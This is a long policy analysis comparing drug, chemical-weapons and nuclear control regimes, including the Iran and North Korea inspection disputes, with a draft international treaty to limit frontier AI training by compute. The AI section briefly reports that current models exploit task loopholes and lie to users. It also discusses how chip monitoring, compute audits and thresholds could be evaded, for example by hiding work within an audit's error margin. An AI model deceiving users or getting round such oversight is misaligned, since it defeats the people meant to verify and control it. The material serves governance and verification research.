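The treaty controls only the drugs on its schedules, so the burden of proof for a new drug falls on whoever wants to control it. A government or the World Health Organization (WHO) can propose a listing. A WHO expert committee then assesses whether people are likely to abuse the drug as they do those already listed, and with what effects. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 member states, votes on the committee's recommendation. Political views can matter as much as the science at this stage. In January 2019 the WHO recommended removing cannabis from Schedule IV, the strictest category, but the Commission did not agree until December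 2020, when it voted 27 to 25 for the change.

The experts also consider what patients would lose if a drug were controlled. In 2018 the WHO committee advised against international control of tramadol, a painkiller that many people misuse in Africa and the Middle East, partly because it is often the only opioid available in poor countries. These reviews take time, and illegal chemists exploit the delay by slightly altering a listed molecule. The Commission can impose provisional controls, but some governments have gone further and listed whole families of drugs, as the EU proposes to do with PFAS. China listed fentanyl-related substances as a class in 2019, and the United States did so permanently in 2025.

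### Diverted pills and missing morphine

The INCB has for many years reported little or no diversion of narcotic drugs from lawful international shipments, which is good evidence that the paired permits work. However, criminals had less need to divert lawful shipments because they could grow their own poppies and, later, make fentanyl in illegal laboratories. The treaty has not come close to ending non-medical drug use. The UN estimates that 316 million people used an illegal drug, or used a medicine non-medically, in 2023, though most of them used cannabis.

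Within a country, the controls depend on an honest definition of medical need. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets an annual production quota for each opioid. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the agency had raised the quota for oxycodone, a strong painkiller, by more than 400% between 2002 and 2013, while opioid overdose deaths were rising. Manufacturers had promoted such drugs for common long-term pain and played down the risk of addiction. Doctors' prescriptions then counted as evidence of need. The authorities measured the quantity accurately enough, but the accepted medical purposes had become so broad that the quota no longer restrained supply.

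Much of the world has the opposite problem, a shortage of opioids for pain relief. The Lancet Commission on palliative care and pain relief reported in 2017 that low-income countries received only 0.1 tonnes of the about 299 tonnes of morphine-equivalent opioids distributed worldwide each year. More than 61 million people a year had serious suffering that palliative care could have relieved. The commission estimated that the missing morphine would cost about $145 million a year at the lowest available prices, so money alone does not explain the shortage.

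Estimates based on past use can help to perpetuate a shortage of morphine. Suppose a country has 40,000 dying patients a year who each need 75 mg of morphine a day for 90 days, or 270 kg in all. If the country used 10 kg last year and the ministry adds 10% annually, the estimate will take 35 years to reach 270 kg. The treaty does not require officials to plan this way, and its preamble calls narcotic drugs indispensable for relieving pain. But officials must account under the treaty for every gram above the estimate, and trade reports do not record patients who die in pain for lack of morphine.

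National laws often restrict medical access to narcotics more than the treaty does. After India passed a strict narcotics law in 1985, a hospital could need several licences at once, and some expired before the others arrived. Medical use of morphine fell by about 97% by 1997, even though India grew opium poppies for export. Parliament simplified the licences in 2014. Uganda has allowed specially trained nurses to prescribe morphine since 2004 and supplies it free as a liquid, which is cheap to make and less attractive to dealers than tablets or injections. Uganda's experience suggests that a poor country can widen access while keeping controls in place.

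### What makes an exemption hold

Almost every ban has exemptions, and a badly drafted exemption can undo the ban. The EU's treatment of asbestos in chlorine plants is a good model. When the EU banned chrysotile, it let member states exempt chrysotile diaphragms in existing plants until they wore out or substitutes became available. That gave owners an argument for continuing indefinitely, since they knew most about whether a substitute would work. In 2016 the EU replaced this condition with a fixed end date of 1 July 2025. Until then, only plants that already had an exemption could use chrysotile, and each needed an environmental permit and had to report its use every year.

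These terms made the exemption easy to police. An inspector could recognise a diaphragm in a named plant, compare the reported quantity with the deliveries, and know the day the use became illegal. Exemptions without such terms have caused trouble. The American act of 1976 in effect exempted 62,000 chemicals from proof indefinitely, in any quantity and for any use. The Chemical Weapons Convention's exception for law enforcement was so loose that the status of the drugs used in the Moscow theatre siege remained unsettled for years.

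Defining the permitted use narrowly matters most when the same product can serve lawful and unlawful ends. A pharmacist can check morphine for cancer pain against a prescription and a diagnosis, whereas the broader category of "pain" allowed manufacturers to expand the market for oxycodone. A limit on quantity helps only if someone other than the seller can judge how much the permitted use requires. The limit must also be adjustable when need grows, or it will harm the people the exemption is meant to serve.

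An expiry date on an exemption puts the burden of proof back on the user, who must explain at each renewal why a substitute is still unavailable. In 2016, Congress allowed the EPA to exempt critical uses from a chemical ban, but only for a limited time. Companies will ask for extensions, as Olin did, and officials may find it hard to refuse if doing so would close a plant that makes chlorine for drinking water. An early application deadline gives officials time to examine that claim and the company time to convert if they reject it.

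These regimes also need a body with the authority and staff to make decisions. The Commission took more than three years after the sunset date to rule on chromium trioxide, and platers lawfully continued to use it in the meantime, so the delay in effect gave them an extension that nobody had justified. Under the narcotics treaty, a shipment without an import certificate normally cannot proceed. This prevents slow officials from weakening the ban, but a hospital that has run out of morphine must go without it while it waits for the certificate.

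## Why states and companies comply, and what happens when they do not

A morphine exporter loses the sale without the right certificate, and that is usually enough to make it apply for one. Governments accept controls for more varied reasons, and can refuse or abandon them in ways that an exporter cannot.

### What each side gains

The NPT offers states without nuclear weapons help with civil nuclear technology. The IAEA trains their staff and supplies equipment, much of it for medicine and farming, and foreign suppliers are more willing to sell reactors and fuel to a country under safeguards. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has generally required buyers outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. In 2008 it exempted India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. India could then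 buy foreign uranium for its civil reactors, a major advantage of treaty membership.

The chemical treaty penalises states that stay out. The US *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, which implement the treaty's trade rules, ban exports of Schedule 1 chemicals to non-parties and, after 28 April 2000, trade with them in Schedule 2 chemicals. Exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-parties require an end-use certificate. The threat of lost trade mattered in Washington. American chemical companies warned in 1997 that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, and the Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect.

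Trade has had less influence on governments with strategic reasons to stay out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are still not full members, and Egypt has long tied its position to Israel's nuclear weapons. Trade incentives work best on governments that have a chemical industry to protect and little desire for chemical weapons. These governments might well have complied anyway, so the number of members overstates the effect of trade.

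Drug companies receive their reward, market access, only after they supply the proof, and they must supply new proof for each new product. A state receives much of its reward when it joins the NPT. If it later leaves, it may lose future supplies, but it keeps its trained physicists and usually its reactors.

### Why a company is easier to hold to its burden

Since 2012, American law has treated a drug as adulterated, and so illegal to sell, if the factory's owner delays, limits or refuses an FDA inspection. The agency does not have to find anything wrong with the drug itself. The FDA has no police powers in India, but the rule still gives factory owners there a reason to admit inspectors, because American officials can stop their shipments at the border and cut them off from American customers.

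A government controls its own border, so inspectors need its cooperation to enter. Wasil and colleagues explain that if it refuses, the IAEA can only supply information to its members and the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, but each member state must then carry them out, and the sanctioned state may find countries willing to keep trading with it.

A state can also leave the NPT on three months' notice, whereas a drug company cannot opt out of American drug law and keep selling in America. The company can challenge the rules in court, but it has to accept the result. This contrast between states and companies is weaker for a company whose closure would hurt the public, such as a maker of chlorine for drinking water, and for a poor state that depends on foreign aid.

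### When inspection could help an attacker

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse to let inspectors look everywhere because the inspectors might learn things that would help an enemy attack. They say full access could remove the fear of cheating, which many scholars use to explain the lack of arms control agreements. By agreeing to limits, rivals could save much of what they spend on their armed forces, which came to about $2.7 trillion worldwide in 2016.

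In their model, one state may secretly arm and a rival watches for signs of it. In a simplified form that ignores the discount for delay, the first state keeps to a deal if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and *τ* is the chance that the rival detects the work if it has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the deal saves, which the rival can offer as a reward and withdraw from a cheat. *G* is the gain from having the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying to build it. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected profit.

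With the invented values *λ* = 0.1, *S* = 10, *G* = 60 and *k* = 1, the expected profit from cheating is 5, and the deal holds only if the rival has at least a 44% chance of detecting the work. If the weapon's value, *G*, rises to 80, the rival needs at least a 67% chance.

Suppose that inspections that detect more than 60% of violations would also reveal so much about the state's defences that its rival would prefer to attack. When *G* is 60, the two sides can agree on inspections with a 44% to 60% chance of detecting a violation. When *G* is 80, no inspection is both strict enough for the rival and safe enough for the inspected state, so both sides pay for an arms race that a deal would have prevented.

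Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards. They reached no similar deal on armies and aircraft, partly because Britain feared inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had. In the 1980s American negotiators first demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere", then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used less intrusive checks, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

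Iraq between 1991 and 2003 is a troubling case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but continued to obstruct inspectors. The inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question staff of the security office that had hidden the programmes. The same office protected Saddam's life, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

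Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq would have accepted full inspections, and avoided the war, if inspections had not endangered the regime. This is hard to establish because they also report that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. That plan would have given Iraq a reason to resist permanent inspections even if they had not threatened Saddam.

### Chemical plants and nuclear sites

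Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, extend the argument to 24 military technologies. They ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and how widely it is used in the armed forces and the economy. Agreement should be hardest where the two uses look alike and the technology is widely used, because inspectors must look closely at places full of unrelated secrets. Drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology belong to this group. Of the three, only biotechnology has an arms control treaty, and that treaty has no inspectors.

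Nuclear plants also need close inspection, since the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But they are usually separate from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces, so inspectors learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial know-how, but they raised no wider military objection and saw that inspections could give Moscow less reason to attack. The trade-off is harsher at a military base, where a state might turn nuclear material into a weapon but inspectors could also learn about its other forces. Coe and Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

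The chemical industry's main worry was losing trade secrets. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1993 of an "unavoidable tradeoff" between verifying compliance with the treaty and protecting trade secrets, but concluded that companies could reduce the danger by preparing in advance. The US Bureau of Industry and Security now advises plant managers to identify their confidential information before inspectors arrive, and routine inspections go ahead on that basis.

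Military secrets are a harder problem. The 1998 American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict such restrictions, but it does not by itself explain why no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A simpler explanation is that potential accusers fear embarrassment.

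### Iran before the bombing

In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in Iran, including an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006. In the 2015 deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium and accept wider inspections. In return, the other parties agreed to lift sanctions.

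The inspectors reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. In May 2018 President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal and restored American sanctions. His administration argued that the deal restricted the nuclear programme too little and ignored Iran's missiles and its part in regional conflicts. Iran continued to comply for about a year, then broke one limit after another, and in 2021 began enriching uranium to 60%. The deal failed even though the monitoring worked. A company that loses its licence after meeting every condition can sue the regulator, but no court could make the United States honour the deal.

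A separate dispute concerned sites that Iran had never declared. Israel publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, in 2018. Inspectors found uranium particles there the next year and later at other undeclared sites. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (31 May 2025) assessed in full the questions that had stayed open since 2019. It concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and had run a structured secret programme until the early 2000s.

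On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three of Iran's main nuclear sites on 22 June.

### Iran since the bombing

The strikes badly damaged the enrichment plants, but they also caused inspectors to lose track of the uranium. *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (Stephanie Liechtenstein, Associated Press, 2026) cites an IAEA estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%. That amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. By November 2026, inspectors had not checked this uranium for 17 months, although the IAEA aims to check it monthly.

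On 28 August 2025, according to Al Jazeera's *US, Israel bomb Iran*, Britain, France and Germany triggered a mechanism in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal to restore UN sanctions. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not block them with a veto. The sanctions returned in late September, although both countries refuse to recognise them. They did not get inspectors into the bombed sites.

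Diplomacy briefly worked better. Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September 2025, and the IAEA (2025) told its Board that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities by November. Iran declared the agreement over that month, after the Board passed another resolution criticizing Iran.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* reports that American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva two days earlier for talks that Omani mediators called productive. In June the two governments agreed to end the war, but the truce broke down two weeks later, according to the association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. In September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council.

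Iran gives several reasons for keeping inspectors out besides the threat of further attack. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that in November Iran objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and asked for assurances that nobody would disclose or exploit what inspectors learned. Its atomic energy chief had earlier demanded a protocol for inspections in wartime, according to Iranian state broadcaster PressTV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). Iran also accuses the IAEA of failing to respond to attacks on sites under its safeguards.

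The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this "stonewalling". They told the Board on 19 November that no technical obstacle prevented access and that inspectors had long been ready to return (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station. They have never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material.

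Iran's fear is reasonable on Coe and Vaynman's account. If inspectors recorded where the surviving uranium was and that information leaked, an attacker would know what to bomb next. A neutral inspectorate reduces this danger only if the inspected state trusts it to keep secrets. But Iran has also refused to say what happened to the uranium, and disclosing how much survived would help an attacker much less than disclosing where it is. Iran may fear that admitting to a large stock would invite an attack. It may also want to keep the option of building a bomb. Either motive would explain its silence, so observers cannot tell from the refusal alone which is at work, as the mistake over Iraq in 2003 showed.

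### How North Korea left

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept safeguards until 1992. Within months, inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites that seemed to hold waste from the separation. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

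In a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the IAEA inspectors that December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day, on the grounds that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The IAEA Board reported the case to the Security Council in February, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, when North Korea tested missiles and then a nuclear weapon.

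### Failures of detection and of enforcement

These cases are often lumped together as failures of inspection, but inspectors did their job in several of them.

| Case | What inspectors established | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | Declared material was in order; they missed the secret programme | Took no action against a programme they had not identified |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | They could not confirm that the programmes had stopped | Kept sanctions, then the United States and its allies invaded |
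| Iran before 2002 | They missed the secret sites until exiles exposed them | Imposed sanctions from 2006 and made a deal in 2015 |
| North Korea, 1992–2003 | They found the discrepancy within months | Made a deal, then imposed no sanctions for three years after the withdrawal |
| Syria after 2013 | They reported for a decade that the declaration was incomplete | Suspended some of its treaty rights |
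| Iran since June 2025 | They reported that they had lost track of the uranium | Restored sanctions and went to war, without regaining access |

Better instruments and wider access might have exposed Iraq's early programme and the Iranian sites sooner, and the Additional Protocol was a response to that weakness in inspections. Such improvements would have made little difference in North Korea, where inspectors already had their evidence and governments could not agree on what to do with it. In 2003, Iraq bore the burden of proof and failed to meet it, and other governments punished it for weapons it no longer had.

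Force has a mixed record as a way to enforce the rules. The threat of air strikes persuaded Syria to surrender its declared chemical weapons stockpile, but the strikes on Iran gave it a reason to hide what remained. Iran had enriched uranium far beyond what its power station needed and had left inspectors' questions unanswered for years, and nobody has bombed the many states whose safeguards records are in order. Some governments may still conclude that North Korea is safer than Iran because it has a bomb.

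### An unequal bargain

Under Article VI of the NPT, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states commit to pursue disarmament in return for the other parties' promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, as the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* summarises. Article VI sets no deadline and provides for no inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, applies the same rule to all its parties and required those with chemical weapons to destroy them under inspection.

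Separate treaties limited American and Russian arsenals, but they depended on both governments' continued consent. Russia stopped allowing inspections under the last of them, New START, in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States responded by revoking Russian inspectors' visas. The treaty expired in February 2026. A state without nuclear weapons that refused inspections would risk being reported to the Security Council, where Russia and the United States both have vetoes.

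The parties review the NPT every five years. Their conference in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row after 2015 and 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) mainly blames a disputed paragraph on Iran's non-compliance, and adds that Russia, China and Iran also blocked a smaller agreement on improving the review process. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) gives more weight to the United States' insistence on mentioning Iran and the five nuclear-armed states' unwillingness to compromise. Jiji Press's *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) attributes the failure to differences over disarmament.

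The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous". The legal effect of such a failure is small, because every existing obligation continues. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) found that governments still strongly support the treaty in words. Most states without nuclear weapons have complied for decades despite the inequality, probably because they do not want their neighbours to have the bomb. Resentment of that inequality is more likely to show when the IAEA needs something extra from them, such as acceptance of the Additional Protocol or a vote against a state in violation.

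### Late dues and missing laws

Inspectorates also rely on money from the states they inspect. In 2025 many members, including some of the largest contributors, paid the OPCW late, so by October it had used up its Working Capital Fund. This reserve covers at most about five weeks of work. Payments at the end of that month kept the OPCW running for the rest of the year. Its regular budget doesn't cover most of the cost of finding and destroying Syria's remaining weapons, so it has to ask for voluntary contributions. The FDA's funding is more reliable. A drug company usually pays a fee of more than $4 million with its application, and it pays promptly because it wants a decision.

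Treaties bind governments, and a government normally needs a national law before it can prosecute a trader for breaking the chemical weapons ban or force a factory to report what it makes. By November 2025, 131 parties to the chemical treaty had comprehensive legislation, three more than a year earlier. The other 62, almost a third, had only partial laws or none. Many of them probably have little chemical industry, which limits the immediate danger. But smugglers can ship precursors through a port where officials have no legal power to seize them, even if the country has no chemical plants.

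## Frontier AI: what carries over from weapons bans and nuclear accounting

Chemical and nuclear inspectors usually know what they are looking for, and much of it is hard to make and impossible to copy. Civilian reactors mostly run on different material from bombs, and many governments that renounced nerve gas no longer wanted it. Frontier AI has some of these features in weaker form.

The most detailed attempt to build on the older treaties comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. MIRI warns that using present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably end in catastrophe. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead, but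 acknowledges that neither government is yet worried enough to sign it.

### Finding something to ban

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that ability, whereas a laboratory can identify sarin from a trace on a swab. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

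The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 require approval and monitoring, while smaller runs are unrestricted. A separate rule bans more than 10^23 operations of further training on a model that exists when the agreement takes effect. The main limit is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best available in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations.

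Like the older regimes, the draft treaty combines a prohibition with permits. In the middle band, the developer must provide its training code, access to its data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the training run in writing, and either can refuse. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

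A treaty can define and ban large training runs, but frontier AI has no dangerous object that an inspector can recognise. Research is harder to define than training runs. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to specify which work advances AI capabilities, so that companies could agree to spend less computing power on it. They found the boundaries too fuzzy for an exact classification. Their definition errs towards counting harmless work as capabilities research, so that less capabilities research is missed.

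### What a purpose test misses

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by a general purpose criterion, which makes a chemical's legality depend on what its holder intends. A similar rule for AI would catch a group that trained a model to design nerve agents, but not a company that intended only to sell a coding assistant and ended up with a model that deceived its users.

Regulating chemicals by their intended purpose works because thiodiglycol, for example, becomes mustard gas only if someone decides to convert it. An AI model's behaviour comes from an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well in training, so its developer may not know how it will act elsewhere. Scher and colleagues note that current models sometimes exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, although their developers try to prevent this. An inspector who checked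 only the company's purpose could therefore approve a dangerous model even if the company answered honestly.

The other half of the criterion, which compares types and quantities with the stated purpose, transfers a little better. A hospital that wanted software to read X-rays could not justify a training run as large as a frontier model's. But a company that sells a general-purpose assistant can justify almost any amount of training, since more training usually improves the product.

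The draft avoids the question of intent by presuming that any unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, whatever the developer says. Similarly, the ceiling on Schedule 1 chemicals applies even when their purpose is permitted.

### The draft's chemical and nuclear precedents

Scher and colleagues list precedents for the draft's articles but caution that a precedent shows only that governments can carry out a measure, not that it will work. Some of the precedents come from arms control, such as the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The table gives the closest parallels in chemical and nuclear governance.

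| Draft agreement | Closest precedent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may train above 10^24 operations | One-tonne limit on a state's Schedule 1 chemicals | Inspectors can weigh a chemical, but must reconstruct a past training run from records |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 needs approval | 180 days' notice of a new Schedule 1 facility | The OPCW cannot refuse the facility, but either set of inspectors can refuse the training |
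| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalent chips must sit in monitored facilities | IAEA accounting for declared nuclear material | A chip's location does not show what it is computing |
| Inspectors track new chips from the factory | Safeguards at enrichment and reprocessing plants | Chip factories serve a much larger civilian market |
| Monitors use cameras and rerun declared work | IAEA cameras, seals and repeat measurements | An operator can change a chip's task in seconds |
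| Parties can request challenge inspections | Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention | The governing council must approve an inspection, instead of voting to block it |
| A state must give 12 months' notice to withdraw | Three months' notice under the NPT | Other parties can act during the notice period to remove the state's capacity to build superintelligence |

The draft puts the burden of proof on whoever owns the chips. If inspectors cannot verify what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch it off. The IAEA, by contrast, can only report a state that fails to account for its uranium.

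Challenge inspections are a weak point in the draft. They need approval from an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China and which takes active decisions by consensus. On that wording, either government could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, whereas under the chemical treaty the accused state has no vote. The draft relies instead on national intelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary*, it commits both governments to run their own verification and forbids parties to interfere with such efforts.

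The draft also allows sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. Such attacks can cause inspectors to lose track of what they were monitoring, as happened with Iran's uranium after the strikes there.

### Chips as the scarce ingredient

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. TSMC depends on chip-printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Two or three firms dominate the market for the special memory the chips need. China is developing its own supply chain, but inspectors could still track most new chips from a small number of factories.

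AI chips are in one respect easier to control than plutonium, which remains usable in bombs for many decades. Owners typically replace the chips after a few years, so a hidden stock would gradually lose its value if nobody could add to it.

Chips already in use are harder to control. The draft covers any cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 operations, and larger clusters would take proportionately less time.

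| H100-equivalent chips | Can governments find them? (Scher and colleagues' view) | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 2 years |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Yes, easily | 3 hours |

The most troubling cases are in the middle of the table. A thousand H100s would cost about $31 million, fit in part of a warehouse and complete a banned training run in less than two weeks. Governments could look for them by checking sales records, interviewing data-centre technicians and protecting whistleblowers. These methods work best when the government wants to find the chips, and a state hiding chips from its treaty partners would have no reason to use such methods.

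### Auditing what the chips do

Inspectors who find a cluster still have to determine what it is computing. Under the draft, they could measure power use and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a trained model does.

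Dean and Larsen's proposal for slowing AI development, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), comes closer to nuclear accounting. AI companies would log all their work in GPU-hours, the time each chip spends on a task, and submit the logs to an audit. The audit would show whether a company had cut the share of computing power it uses for capabilities research, for example from 66% to 20%. They argue that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

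A 6% error is small enough to confirm a cut from 66% to 20%, but much too large to enforce a limit on single training runs. In a company with a million H100-equivalents, it could hide the work of 60,000 chips. At the draft's rate, those chips would perform 10^24 operations in less than five hours. Plutonium accounting at large reprocessing plants has the same problem.

Model weights, the file of numbers that training produces, are also harder to account for than nuclear material because they can be copied. When a thief takes 8 kg of plutonium, the plant's stock falls by 8 kg, but copying weights leaves the original in place and nothing missing from the inventory. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's main limit, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. The draft allows people to keep using these models and restricts only further training.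 It has to stop new models from being trained, because inspectors could not account for copies afterwards.

### Why a compute threshold ages

A fixed limit on operations becomes more permissive as developers learn to get better results from each operation. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, an unchanged limit permits *r*^*t* times as much effective training after *t* years.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated *r* by combining the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, *C*. They assumed that

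*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is the number of training operations and *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. To find *k*, they compared larger and smaller models that the same company had trained with the same methods. On average *k* was 0.168, and among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold.

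| Years without a change in the limit | Effective training permitted, threefold gains | Effective training permitted, sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 6 times |
| 2 | 9 times | 36 times |
| 3 | 27 times | 216 times |
| 5 | 243 times | 7,776 times |

After three years, a legal run of 10^24 operations would achieve what originally took 2.7 × 10^25 operations at the slower rate, or 2.2 × 10^26 at the faster one. Only about 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4. To keep the limit equally strict, the authorities would have to cut it to 3.7 × 10^22 at the slower rate or 4.6 × 10^21 at the faster one. The second figure is below the threshold where the draft's monitoring begins. A cluster of 16 H100s, which would originally have needed two years to train a model at the limit, could train an equally capable one in 27 days at the slower rate or about three and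 a half days at the faster one.

Plutonium thresholds have changed far less. The amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends mainly on how its nuclei absorb and release neutrons, which engineers cannot change, though better designs reduce it somewhat. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, and the lowest estimate for skilled makers today is about 3 kg, so the requirement has halved in 80 years. Uranium enrichment has improved much faster. Gas centrifuges use roughly a fiftieth of the electricity that older enrichment plants needed, which makes a plant easier to hide. But a bomb still needs kilograms of uranium, which inspectors can measure, whereas technical progress in AI lowers the required quantity itself.

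How fast a compute limit ages is very uncertain. Across the three families of models that Ho and colleagues studied, the yearly gain ranged from none to fiftyfold. They also assumed the same rate for large and small training runs, but *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones. A limit as low as 10^24 operations might therefore age more slowly than the record of the largest models suggests. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested methods from 2019 to 2025 in very small runs of 10^19 operations, and found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9-fold a year, and an unchanged limit would permit about seven times as much effective training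 after three years.

Average rates also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design behind today's language models alone cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A regulator that lowered its limit on a fixed schedule would fall behind after such a jump.

### What Anthropic disclosed

In December 2026 the AI company Anthropic released figures showing that training compute is now a poor guide to a model's capability. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Outsiders had generally assumed that the models took more. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 limit alone could miss capable models,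 according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The company had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported a California AI law, but since June it has recommended 10^25.

These models used up to 100 times the computation that the draft allows. If training became three times as efficient each year, a developer could train a model that once needed 10^26 operations within a limit of 10^24 after about four years. If it became six times as efficient each year, this would take about two and a half years. The limit would then no longer prevent anyone from training the equivalent of a leading 2026 model.

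backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure bad news for any treaty that relies on verifying compute, since unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Another contributor to the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had described most of its models, so its strongest might have used more, and that everything depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nobody knows that figure.

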